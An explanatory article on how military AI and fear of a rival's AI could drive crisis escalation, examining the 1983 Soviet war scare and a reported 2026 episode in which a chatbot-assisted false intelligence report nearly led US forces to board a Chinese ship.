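# How military AI could push leaders toward escalation, and how fear of a rival's AI affects crises

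## How AI enters a crisis decision and what escalation means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance data, pick out targets, draft intelligence reports and suggest courses of action. Some weapons also fire automatically. Scholars of nuclear strategy and international security study how this affects decisions in a crisis, when two states are close to war and their leaders have little time and poor information. They worry that a government that relies on machine advice, or on machines that respond within seconds, may take a more violent step than it otherwise would. They also worry that a government that cannot tell what its rival's AI can do may become anxious enough to mobilise or strike too early.

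### What counts as escalation

*Escalation* is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. This definition follows *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote for the US Air Force. A bombing campaign can grow for weeks without either side treating it as a new kind of war, while a small act can be a major escalation if it crosses a line the other side has drawn. Strategists call these lines thresholds, and the enemy often cannot see them. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at an air-defence target because the missile suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major step up in the war. A threshold may not exist until someone crosses it. RAND's analysts, for example,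 could not predict how their own government would react if an enemy destroyed American satellites.

Escalation comes about in different ways:

- *Deliberate escalation* is escalation by choice. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to break a stalemate, knowing that it was widening the war.
- *Inadvertent escalation* follows from an intended act whose escalatory effect the actor did not foresee, as with the Tomahawks.
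- *Accidental escalation* follows from an event that nobody ordered. In March 2022 an Indian missile flew into Pakistan and came down in a thinly populated area. India called it an accident and nobody was hurt, but CNAS's *Time to Act* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, recalls the fear that Pakistan would answer in kind.

Deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation call for different remedies. Threats of retaliation may deter a deliberate step, but they don't prevent a misfire. *Dangerous Thresholds* recommends training, discipline and clear rules for the use of force to address accidents. For inadvertent escalation, it recommends learning the other side's thresholds and announcing one's own.

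*Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, a 2023 brief by Hoffman and Kim for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), links each form of escalation to a failure of AI. Accidental escalation could begin when an attack that uses AI, or tampers with the enemy's AI, sets off failures the attacker did not plan. For example, hackers might try to blind one radar network and cause a fault that spreads to the system that warns of nuclear attack. Inadvertent escalation could follow when an AI system that is insecure, poorly trained or unsuited to its task gives bad information to people who act on it in good faith. Deliberate escalation could follow when a government discovers that someone has compromised one of its AI systems, no longer knows whether its most important weapons would work or survive, and decides to escalate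 because war already seems close.

All of these are reasoned possibilities, not past events. They share a dilemma that is central to CSET's brief. Commanders adopt AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy, but relying on it creates new uncertainty about when the AI will fail and what will happen then.

### One decision, from sensor to leader

Take two hostile neighbours with nuclear weapons, A and B, in a tense week. One of A's satellites passes over a base in B and photographs empty sheds that held mobile missile launchers the day before.

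AI first enters a crisis decision at detection, when software compares a new image with old ones and flags any change. If the software mistakes a shadow for an empty shed, a human analyst can still open the image, notice the error, and dismiss the alert.

If the alert appears to be correct, the analyst has to summarise what it means, perhaps with a *language model*, an AI system that learns from text to answer questions and write reports, but can invent facts. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that layout and phrasing may also push a reader towards an escalatory conclusion, even when the system recommends nothing. For example, "launchers absent from base" and "launchers moving to firing positions" could both describe the same photograph.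 The analyst can check the draft against the image, but people further up the chain of command will probably see only the sentence, so a mistake the analyst misses becomes harder to catch.

Staff officers then turn the report into options. They may use a *decision-support system*, which is software that analyses information or recommends actions to the person making the decision. Some of these systems only describe a situation, while others predict what will happen next or recommend a response. Prediction works well when physics governs the outcome, such as where a missile will land. But A's staff want to know B's intentions, and SIPRI's researchers note that prediction works much less well for intentions. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, adds that a system may recommend a coercive step with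 unwarranted confidence.

The best-known system at this stage is the US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, which combines data from many sources and helps staffs choose targets. According to a 2026 study from CSET, an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Maven helped its forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, in remarks that Breaking Defense published. By September more than 100,000 personnel were using the system, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. These figures show wide use but not how much of the judgement behind each strike came from software,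 which Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) called unclear in the war's first weeks. Newer tools are meant to be faster still. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, describes one that uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little step-by-step instruction.

The options go to a commander or, if the matter is serious enough, to the head of government. A leader can refuse, wait, ask for a second source or call the other side. How much protection this gives depends on the country. In France, Russia and the United States one person can order a nuclear strike, while China may require a collective decision. Russia and the United States also keep some nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes of a warning. India and China would need longer because they usually store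 warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime.

AI advice could reach this level too. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) imagined an AI adviser to the US National Security Council during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They thought it might slow decisions and challenge assumptions, or might make groupthink worse.

Some weapons can fire without a decision from the staff or the leader. An air-defence battery in automatic mode fires when an incoming object meets conditions that people set in advance, because a person would react too slowly. The last real chance to stop it from firing may have been when an officer switched that mode on. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) raises a similar concern about whole battles, where commanders may lose control of escalation if the fighting moves faster than people can make decisions.

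On paper, A has a person at nearly every point. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, promised in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported. But the right to refuse means little without the time and information to use it. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every minute and a half, though each could have had a longer review, because many officers work in parallel and planners can prepare targets before a war. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Existing rules do not settle the matter. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers weapons but not decision-support systems (Rosen and Anderson-Samways, *AI Decision Support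 Systems*).

### Two claims about leaders

AI's advice and its speed may both change what leaders choose. People may show *automation bias*, relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, or *algorithm aversion*, rejecting output that is accurate enough to rely on. Either can be dangerous in a crisis, because staff may act on a false alarm or ignore a correct report that the launchers have only gone for repairs.

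*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, explains that a human check may fail because automation bias erodes a user's ability to operate a system responsibly and to judge how far to trust it. Speed makes this worse because even an officer who understands the system has less chance to question its answer when in a hurry. The RAND study treats it as nearly an axiom that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons", but adds that faster forces cross thresholds faster. Much the same applies to AI advice, since people still decide whether to escalate but may reach that decision sooner. Chernavskikh and Palayer worry less that governments will remove people from the process than that those who remain will lack the conditions they need to exercise judgement.

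AI might also make escalation less likely, because better sensors and faster analysis could give a leader more time to think. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, lists longer decision time and help with de-escalation among AI's possible benefits. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* rejects the idea that AI will start a nuclear war any time soon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect depends more on psychology and organisational behaviour than on the technology. If so, whether AI makes escalation more or less likely is an open question that only evidence about people can settle.

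The other claim, about the rival's AI, starts from a problem older than computers. B may have moved its launchers because it feared an attack on the base. To A, the movement looks like preparation to fire, so A disperses its own launchers, and B's satellites then photograph A's empty launcher sheds. This is a *security dilemma*, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe. *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, links this dilemma to inadvertent escalation, because each side can mistake the other's reaction for unprovoked hostility.

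Whether the spiral ends in war depends partly on *crisis stability*, which means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. It is strongest when both have a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If B's launchers can hide, A gains nothing by attacking them, since enough would survive to hit back. But software that searches satellite images and radar data might find them. If B's leaders believe A can do this, they have a reason to fire before they lose the launchers. The strength of that reason depends on how likely they think an attack is and what they would lose by waiting. Firing then would be a *pre-emptive attack*, which means striking first because an enemy attack seems imminent. A *preventive attack* means striking now because the attacker expects its rival to be stronger later, for instance because the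 rival's AI is improving quickly.

B's leaders may not know what A's software can do, which may make them anxious rather than afraid. Fear has a definite object, while *anxiety* is apprehension about an uncertain or ill-defined threat. A government that has counted two hundred enemy missiles can fear them and plan against them, but it can't assess an enemy's software the same way because satellites can photograph launchers but not code. CNA lists the difficulty of assessing how AI shifts the military balance as a source of nuclear risk in its own right, because the assessment shapes what leaders choose. A's AI can therefore affect B's decisions even if it doesn't work, as long as B believes it might.

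How much B should worry may depend on its arsenal. SIPRI's researchers expect key parts of the retaliatory forces of technologically advanced nuclear states to remain able to survive a first strike in the near term, and they see more danger for smaller arsenals such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan. An anxious government might also wait, ask questions or back down instead of attacking, so the claim that fear leads to escalation needs evidence about what leaders do as well as what they feel.

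### What kinds of evidence exist

Nobody has identified a war that AI started, and researchers can't run the same real crisis with and without AI. The evidence therefore comes from substitutes for real crises, each of which leaves out something important.

Incidents involve real officers and real stakes. In 2026, for example, a false AI-assisted report led US forces to prepare to board a Chinese ship, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. But known incidents are few, and governments keep much of the record secret. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether the same people would have made the same mistake without the software.

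Survey experiments solve the problem of comparison by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a story, such as one with advice from a machine and one with advice from a person, so that a difference in the answers can be attributed to the story. But respondents risk nothing, and the results depend on who is surveyed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. It finds some evidence that the cadets' trust in AI matched its strengths and risks better than that of civilians of similar age and education. Results from the public may therefore overstate how much officers misplace their trust in AI, and results from cadets may not apply to presidents.

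A *wargame* is a structured exercise in which players take the roles of decision-makers in a fictional conflict. Unlike a questionnaire, it includes opponents who react, colleagues who argue, and time pressure, but its samples are small. *The Prompt War* (2025) raises this problem for games that mix people with AI, which organisers cannot run often enough to isolate what drives the AI's decisions. A game's design can also bias its result. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites Emery's hypothesis that highly abstract, computer-assisted games produce more escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the human and ethical consequences of war. Random assignment helps with some of these problems. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used it in a series of crisis games in 2023, varying what players knew about a rival's AI.

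Kenneth Payne notes in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that language models can play the leaders in thousands of simulated crises, which would be prohibitively expensive with people. These simulations directly measure the behaviour of models. Payne sees resemblances to human leaders, but these are weak grounds for predicting what a president would do, and Payne also found systematic differences between models. The results are most relevant to real crises if leaders or their staffs take advice from similar systems.

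Game theorists use formal argument instead of players. They write down what each side wants and knows, then work out what a rational actor would do. This can prove that, under certain assumptions, two governments that both prefer peace might still fight, but it cannot show that real governments fit those assumptions. Invented scenarios are less formal. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Johnson (2025) describes a "2030 Flash War" in which a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel, AI systems on both sides treat routine moves as hostile, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. Johnson uses such stories to bring out paths to war that ordinary analysis may miss, and they are useful for that. But Johnson chose the ending, so the 48 hours are not an estimate of how fast a real crisis would move.

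## The Soviet war scare of 1983

Between 1981 and 1984, Soviet intelligence officers searched Western countries for signs of a surprise nuclear attack that no Western government was planning. A computer model in Moscow tracked how far the Soviet Union had fallen behind the United States, and new satellites monitored American missile fields for launches. In November 1983, part of the Soviet air force loaded weapons in response to a NATO exercise. The computer model and satellites were not AI in today's sense, but this is the best-documented case of a confrontation between nuclear powers that combined anxious leaders, machine analysis and automated warning.

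Most of the detail comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The US government released a censored version in October 2015, and historians still argue about the review's conclusions.

### Why Soviet leaders felt exposed

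The Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, but a surprise attack could have destroyed a large share of them. Bombers needed hours or days to prepare, and most missile submarines were in port. The board used American computer simulations to estimate that the surviving forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that Soviet war aims required. Soviet doctrine also taught that the side that launched massed nuclear strikes first had an overwhelming advantage, so crisis stability was weak from Moscow's point of view.

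Western forces added to Soviet unease. Eighty-three American, British, Canadian and Norwegian ships sailed undetected near Soviet waters in 1981, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents.

Soviet leaders also worried about warning time. Their radars gave about 13 minutes' notice of American land-based missiles. New radars in 1981 and full satellite coverage of the American missile fields in 1983 raised that to about 30 minutes. Then NATO prepared to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983, and Soviet planners calculated that these could reach Moscow in about eight minutes. The Pershing II's range was actually 1,800 kilometres, too short to hit Moscow from its planned bases, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500. The Soviets overestimated what the missile could do even though it was a weapon that spies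 could count and photograph.

The leadership would usually have had at most ten minutes to confer and give orders. Probably no more than three politicians could authorise a launch, and one of them, General Secretary Yuri Andropov, was gravely ill with kidney disease by the autumn of 1983. If they failed to act, the missiles would stay in their silos. The Soviet Union later addressed this weakness with Perimeter, a semi-automatic retaliation system.

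### Operation RYAN and its computer model

*RYAN* is a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack". Some documents use VRYAN, where the V stands for "surprise". In May 1981, Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told a KGB conference that the new US administration was preparing for war and might strike first. He made warning of such an attack the service's top priority, and military intelligence received the same task.

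The KGB had already developed the computer model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979, after telling the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without one. According to the board, the model held 40,000 weighted elements. American intelligence never obtained the individual elements, but they reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves.

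The program turned all this into one number, Soviet power as a percentage of American power:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | The combined economic, military and political power of the United States |
| 70 | A desirable level for the Soviet Union |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The reported Soviet score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

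The score measured relative strength, not American intentions. KGB analysts linked the two by assuming that a United States with decisive superiority might be inclined to attack. The model could not test that assumption, because it would give a strong rival the same score whether or not that rival meant to attack. The weights were also human judgements, drawn from a war fought before either side had nuclear missiles.

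If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage in the board's review describes a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, though an attack prompted by a falling score, with no sign of an imminent enemy strike, would be closer to a preventive one. But the board knew of no link between the model and Soviet operational plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans around it. The score of 45 dates from 1984, so it cannot explain what Soviet forces did in November 1983.

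The Politburo reportedly received monthly reports from the model, but how much its members relied on them is unknown. The board suspected that a single, scientific-looking figure appealed to the members because nearly all had trained as engineers, which is plausible but only a guess. The Soviet Union's allies were less impressed. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) quotes Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, who warned from experience that Soviet plans for computers might never produce a working system.

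### How orders for alarming signs produced more of them

In February 1983 Moscow sent the KGB's London station and others in NATO countries a standing order to uncover preparations for a nuclear attack. KGB headquarters believed a strike would come seven to ten days after NATO's preliminary decision to launch it, so it wanted early clues. Officers had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing new, which the KGB had never before required.

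The lists of clues grew long and odd. They included flows of money and gold on Wall Street, movements of fine jewellery and rare paintings, blood drives, and activity at banks, slaughterhouses and post offices. Some had a rationale; a government that expects casualties may well collect blood, for example. But hospitals need blood in peacetime too, so Moscow could not tell from a report of a blood drive alone whether it was preparation for war.

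None of the London officers who worked on these reports believed an attack was close, and two told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, but the officers sent material anyway. In March 1984 the chief had an officer report a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. The story came from a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent a second urgent message after listening to a BBC report. KGB field reports usually left out their specific sources, so headquarters could not easily tell that the information came from British news. That same month headquarters praised London's report on a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting.

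The board called this a self-reinforcing cycle, in which worried leaders asked for more reports, which made them more worried. The cycle didn't depend on anyone in London trusting a machine. The people who knew how weak the evidence was had no incentive to say so, and the data reached leaders without their doubts.

Much of this account comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence and defected in 1985. Its most vivid examples date from 1984, after the tensest weeks had passed. But Gordievsky thought that reports his station sent in the summer of 1983 might have added to the alarm.

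### The false alarm of 26 September

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations between the superpowers worsened further. Later that month Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites, south of Moscow. Shortly after midnight on 26 September the system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more.

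The satellites were designed to detect the bright exhaust of rockets rising from the American missile fields. According to the usual explanation, sunlight reflected off high clouds that night at an angle that made it look like exhaust, and the software classified the reflections as launches.

Petrov described his reasoning in interviews after the Soviet Union collapsed. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles at once, because an attack with five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar showed nothing, although it could not have detected the missiles until some minutes after launch. He reported a false alarm to his superiors without being certain he was right. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* describes him as ignoring the warnings and not informing his superiors,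 which doesn't match his own account.

Petrov avoided automation bias because he had an independent idea of what an attack would look like and could compare the alarm with it. But his best argument worked only against this particular error, because a fault that displayed five hundred launches would have matched his idea of an attack.

The Conversation also credits Petrov with averting a panicked retaliation. That is possible but unproven, since he did not control any weapons. Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and they might have waited for radar confirmation. The satellites more than doubled the warning time for land-based missiles, but the episode shows that they also created a new source of false alarms.

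### Able Archer 83

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the 1983 script, Soviet troops had crossed into West Germany on 4 November, using chemical weapons. NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities, and when these failed to stop the advance, it launched an all-out attack.

Able Archer was mainly an exchange of messages between headquarters, but some features were new or realistic enough to alarm an observer. NATO tested new release procedures and simulated raising its forces from normal readiness to general alert, whereas earlier scenarios had kept them at general alert throughout. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads. During the larger series of exercises that ended with Able Archer, the United States flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe on 170 flights under radio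 silence, according to Jones and colleagues. Soviet planners had long assumed that a NATO surprise attack would begin under cover of a training exercise. The Soviet Union had itself used exercises as cover to send troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

The Soviet military response was larger than in earlier years. On the evening of 2 November, commanders put the fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany on heightened alert, with one squadron in each regiment to be armed and ready within 30 minutes. If every regiment complied, at least 108 aircraft were armed and ready. One squadron had trouble balancing its load, which suggested to American analysts that it was loading wartime weapons for the first time. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. An air army in Poland also went on alert, and an American intercept report described "preparations for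 immediate use of nuclear weapons" there. From 4 to 10 November, Soviet air units suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. The alert had ended by 11 November.

The alert was probably a planned precaution rather than a panicked reaction to something NATO did during the exercise. Soviet intelligence apparently expected the exercise between 3 and 11 November, and the alert began just before that period. The board put the exercise at 7 to 11 November, though some accounts start it several days earlier. *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival* published online by Unredacted, cites a US Air Force report to dispute one such account, which gives 2 to 11 November.

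Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw a report of the East German alert on the morning of 5 November. His commander asked whether American forces should raise their own readiness. Perroots advised waiting because the evidence was too thin. He did not learn of the alert in Poland until December, and nobody had noticed the halt in flying, because it overlapped with a weekend and a Soviet holiday. In a memorandum that the National Security Archive has posted, he later wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given with complete information.

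Better intelligence might therefore have made the crisis worse. According to Gordievsky, KGB analysts had predicted that the West would attack from the alert level State Orange, which NATO was simulating that week. A real American alert then could have looked like the sign they were waiting for. Officials who reviewed the memorandum in 1989 saw the same problem and noted that Perroots believed he had made the right judgement for the wrong reasons.

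Signs of Soviet fear made President Ronald Reagan want to reassure the Soviets. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that they were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. His former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said in 1988 that the war scare had not caused Reagan's later turn to diplomacy, which Reagan had planned for his second term.

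### What historians dispute

In two 1984 estimates, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was largely propaganda. The board rejected this in 1990. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and it thought some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. Its evidence was the air alert, the secret orders to KGB stations, the testimony of Gordievsky and other sources, and a series of measures at home, such as keeping army trucks back from the 1984 harvest. These steps were expensive and often secret, which made them poor propaganda. Even so, the board found the depth of Soviet concern hard to gauge, and the United States had detected no large-scale preparations for war. *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), a study by a CIA historian, also concluded that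 the war scare was real.

*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) makes the main case against a near-war, using archives from across the former Warsaw Pact. Miles argues that Soviet leaders never seriously believed that Able Archer hid an attack and never considered launching first. On this account, RYAN was still a fledgling research project in 1983 and could not have warned of an attack. The claim that it did rests on Gordievsky, whose smuggled documents prove that the programme existed but do not connect it with the exercise. Soviet memoirs don't mention Able Archer. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, remembered the shooting down of the airliner as the decade's most dangerous moment. Miles also quotes Andropov telling the head of East Germany's secret police in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war".

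That remark is weaker evidence than it seems, because only weeks earlier Andropov had told the KGB that an American first strike was possible. He may have exaggerated the danger to his subordinates, played it down to reassure an ally, or been unsure himself. The KGB's archives have never been generally open, so omissions from memoirs and allied files cannot establish what a few men in Moscow thought in November 1983.

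The board believed that the model had been running since 1979, while Miles describes the whole programme as far from operational. Both accounts may be partly right, because a crude program could have produced monthly scores while the wider warning system remained unfinished. The board's source is still secret. Jones and colleagues think it was probably Gordievsky, but the board dated the information to 1987, two years after his defection, and presented it as support for what he had said.

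The biggest gap in the evidence is between RYAN's intelligence reports and the air alert. Gordievsky knew nothing about the alert, and the public evidence about it does not show that RYAN caused it. No known document connects the two, though in the popular story a computer and a flood of bad reports frightened Soviet leaders into arming their bombers.

Some facts hold whichever view is right. The KGB ordered its officers to look for signs of an attack, and Soviet air units responded more strongly to Able Archer than to earlier exercises. The State Department historians who published Perroots's memorandum consider that difference unquestionable but say the reason for it remains unclear. The satellite system reported missiles that did not exist. Nobody has produced evidence that Soviet leaders decided to launch or came close to doing so.

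The board's main criticism of the 1984 estimates also holds however the dispute is resolved. It said analysts had chosen the explanation they thought most likely, when they should have judged both how probable each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Washington would lose little by taking Soviet fear seriously if it was an act, but if the fear was real and Washington dismissed it, the next provocative exercise could raise the risk of war. Even an analyst who thought propaganda was the more likely explanation would have had reason to plan that exercise as though the fear were real.

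## A false AI report and the plan to board a Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false. An analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the error. Unlike the KGB's London officers, who had passed on alarming material they did not believe, the analyst apparently believed the chatbot.

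### What CNN reported

Lillis and Cohen made the episode public on CNN on 18 September 2026. It began with intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, although Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) places the analyst who used it at the wider Special Operations Command. The analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and answered that the cargo included nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report and circulated it within the military.

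Commanders planned to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned how the analyst had made it, and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They halted the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

CNN's account, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes at length, relies on four anonymous sources. All four described plans to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and one other source said that planes were in the air. The phrases "entirely false" and "almost started a war", which made the headlines, both came from one person.

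Other outlets have blurred the story. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that the analyst discovered the error, but in CNN's text, the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the mistake. If the analyst had caught the error, that would be some evidence that people check their own AI-assisted work. On CNN's account, the analyst missed it, and it travelled a long way before anyone stopped it.

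CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official suggested that the distinction may matter little, because the internal tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The published accounts also omit the ship's name, the date and the level of command that would have approved the boarding, so readers cannot tell whether the defense secretary or the president knew about the plan.

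It's also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive calls it a hallucination, which means the model invented something. But CNN says the chatbot misidentified the material, which could also describe a more ordinary error. Some equipment for nuclear programmes, such as vacuum pumps, has civilian uses too, so a model could read a manifest correctly and still be wrong about what the cargo was for. It might take an engineer to spot that error, whereas anyone who opened the manifest could see that a cargo had been invented.

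The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. A Defense Department official later told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

China's state-run Global Times published the views of two analysts in Feng (2026), *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. Shen Yi of Fudan University said that cooperation between the two countries on AI safety had become a practical requirement of crisis management, and that it need not involve sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. Their remarks are mild for a story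 about armed Americans preparing to board a Chinese ship, possibly because President Xi Jinping was due in Washington four days later and AI was expected to be on the agenda.

### How close it came to war

The source's claim that the report "almost started a war" was a judgement about what China would have done. The Maritime Executive expected a boarding to have a much less serious result, a significant diplomatic incident.

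An older case supports the milder forecast. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such cargo. China protested bitterly, but nobody fired a shot. The case also shows that American intelligence could make this kind of mistake without a chatbot.

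The comparison is limited because China agreed to the 1993 inspection and no war was under way around the ship. In 2026, armed Americans would have boarded without warning during a war. If the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby, people at the scene might have started shooting before either government could intervene.

CSET's scheme would classify a boarding as inadvertent escalation, but the label is imperfect. The officers who planned to board the Chinese ship presumably knew that Beijing would object, so they may have knowingly accepted a risk of escalation because of a false report. If so, they needed to understand their own report better, since knowing more about China's thresholds would not have helped them.

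### Where a check could have worked

CNN's sources did not describe the reviews that the report went through. Still, the sequence of events suggests several points at which someone could have caught the error:

1. When the chatbot answered, the analyst could have compared the answer with the manifest and with each intercept that the chatbot had used.
2. When the analyst turned the answer into a report, a note could have told readers that a chatbot had identified the cargo.
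3. Before the report went out, a second analyst could have tried to reach the same conclusion from the original material.
4. When commanders received it, they could have asked whether any other agency had evidence about the ship.
5. Before the aircraft took off, planners could have made the launch depend on an answer to that question.
6. Before the boarding, officials could examine the report more closely, and this is the check that worked.

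Early checks are much easier and safer than late ones. Opening a manifest takes an analyst a few minutes and alarms nobody. By the time aircraft are in the air, commanders have committed crews and fuel, and may be reluctant to stop over a doubt about paperwork. A Chinese crew or satellite could also detect the aircraft, and Beijing would have to guess what they were for.

The episode was arguably a success for human control, because people found the mistake and nobody boarded the ship. The published accounts do not explain why officials rechecked the intelligence. If a rule required a final review, it would probably catch the next error too, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the outcome depended on who was on duty, much as it did with Petrov in 1983. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, which makes it more important to know why officials rechecked.

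### How a standard format can hide a weak source

Military readers handle far more reports than they can investigate, so they use a document's form as a rough guide to its quality. They have learned to associate the headings and tone of a standard intelligence report with the work that normally comes first, in which someone gathers the evidence, judges how reliable it is and often has a colleague review it. For most of the history of intelligence this was a reasonable shortcut, because writing a convincing report took an expert some effort.

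A language model can produce the same headings and tone in seconds without any of that work. The familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The wording may have helped too. An officer who saw the answer in a chatbot might have asked for proof, but once AI had rewritten it, the officer could no longer see where it came from.

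Mixing sources makes the problem worse. Suppose the chatbot found a dubious claim about the ship's cargo on a public website, and an intercepted message that mentioned the ship but not its cargo. A summary of both could truthfully cite secret signals intelligence, which would make the claim seem more credible even though it came entirely from the website. CNN's account does not establish that this happened, but someone who read only the finished report could not have ruled it out.

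The KGB's unsourced cables from London caused a similar problem without any AI. The remedy in both cases is to attach the source to the claim so every later reader can see it. A reviewer would still have to check the source, and people may check less carefully when a machine has done the work. Defense One (2026) described research at the Wharton business school in which users relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

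### Why most alarms about a rare cargo are false

Even a fairly accurate tool will be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm about something very rare. Suppose that 1 ship in 10,000 carries nuclear weapons components, and that a tool examines the records of every ship. It flags 90% of the ships that carry components and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. All these numbers are invented. In a million ships, the results would be:

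| | Carrying components | Innocent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 flagged ships, only 90 carry components. The chance that a flagged ship is guilty is therefore 90 divided by 10,089, or about 0.9%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

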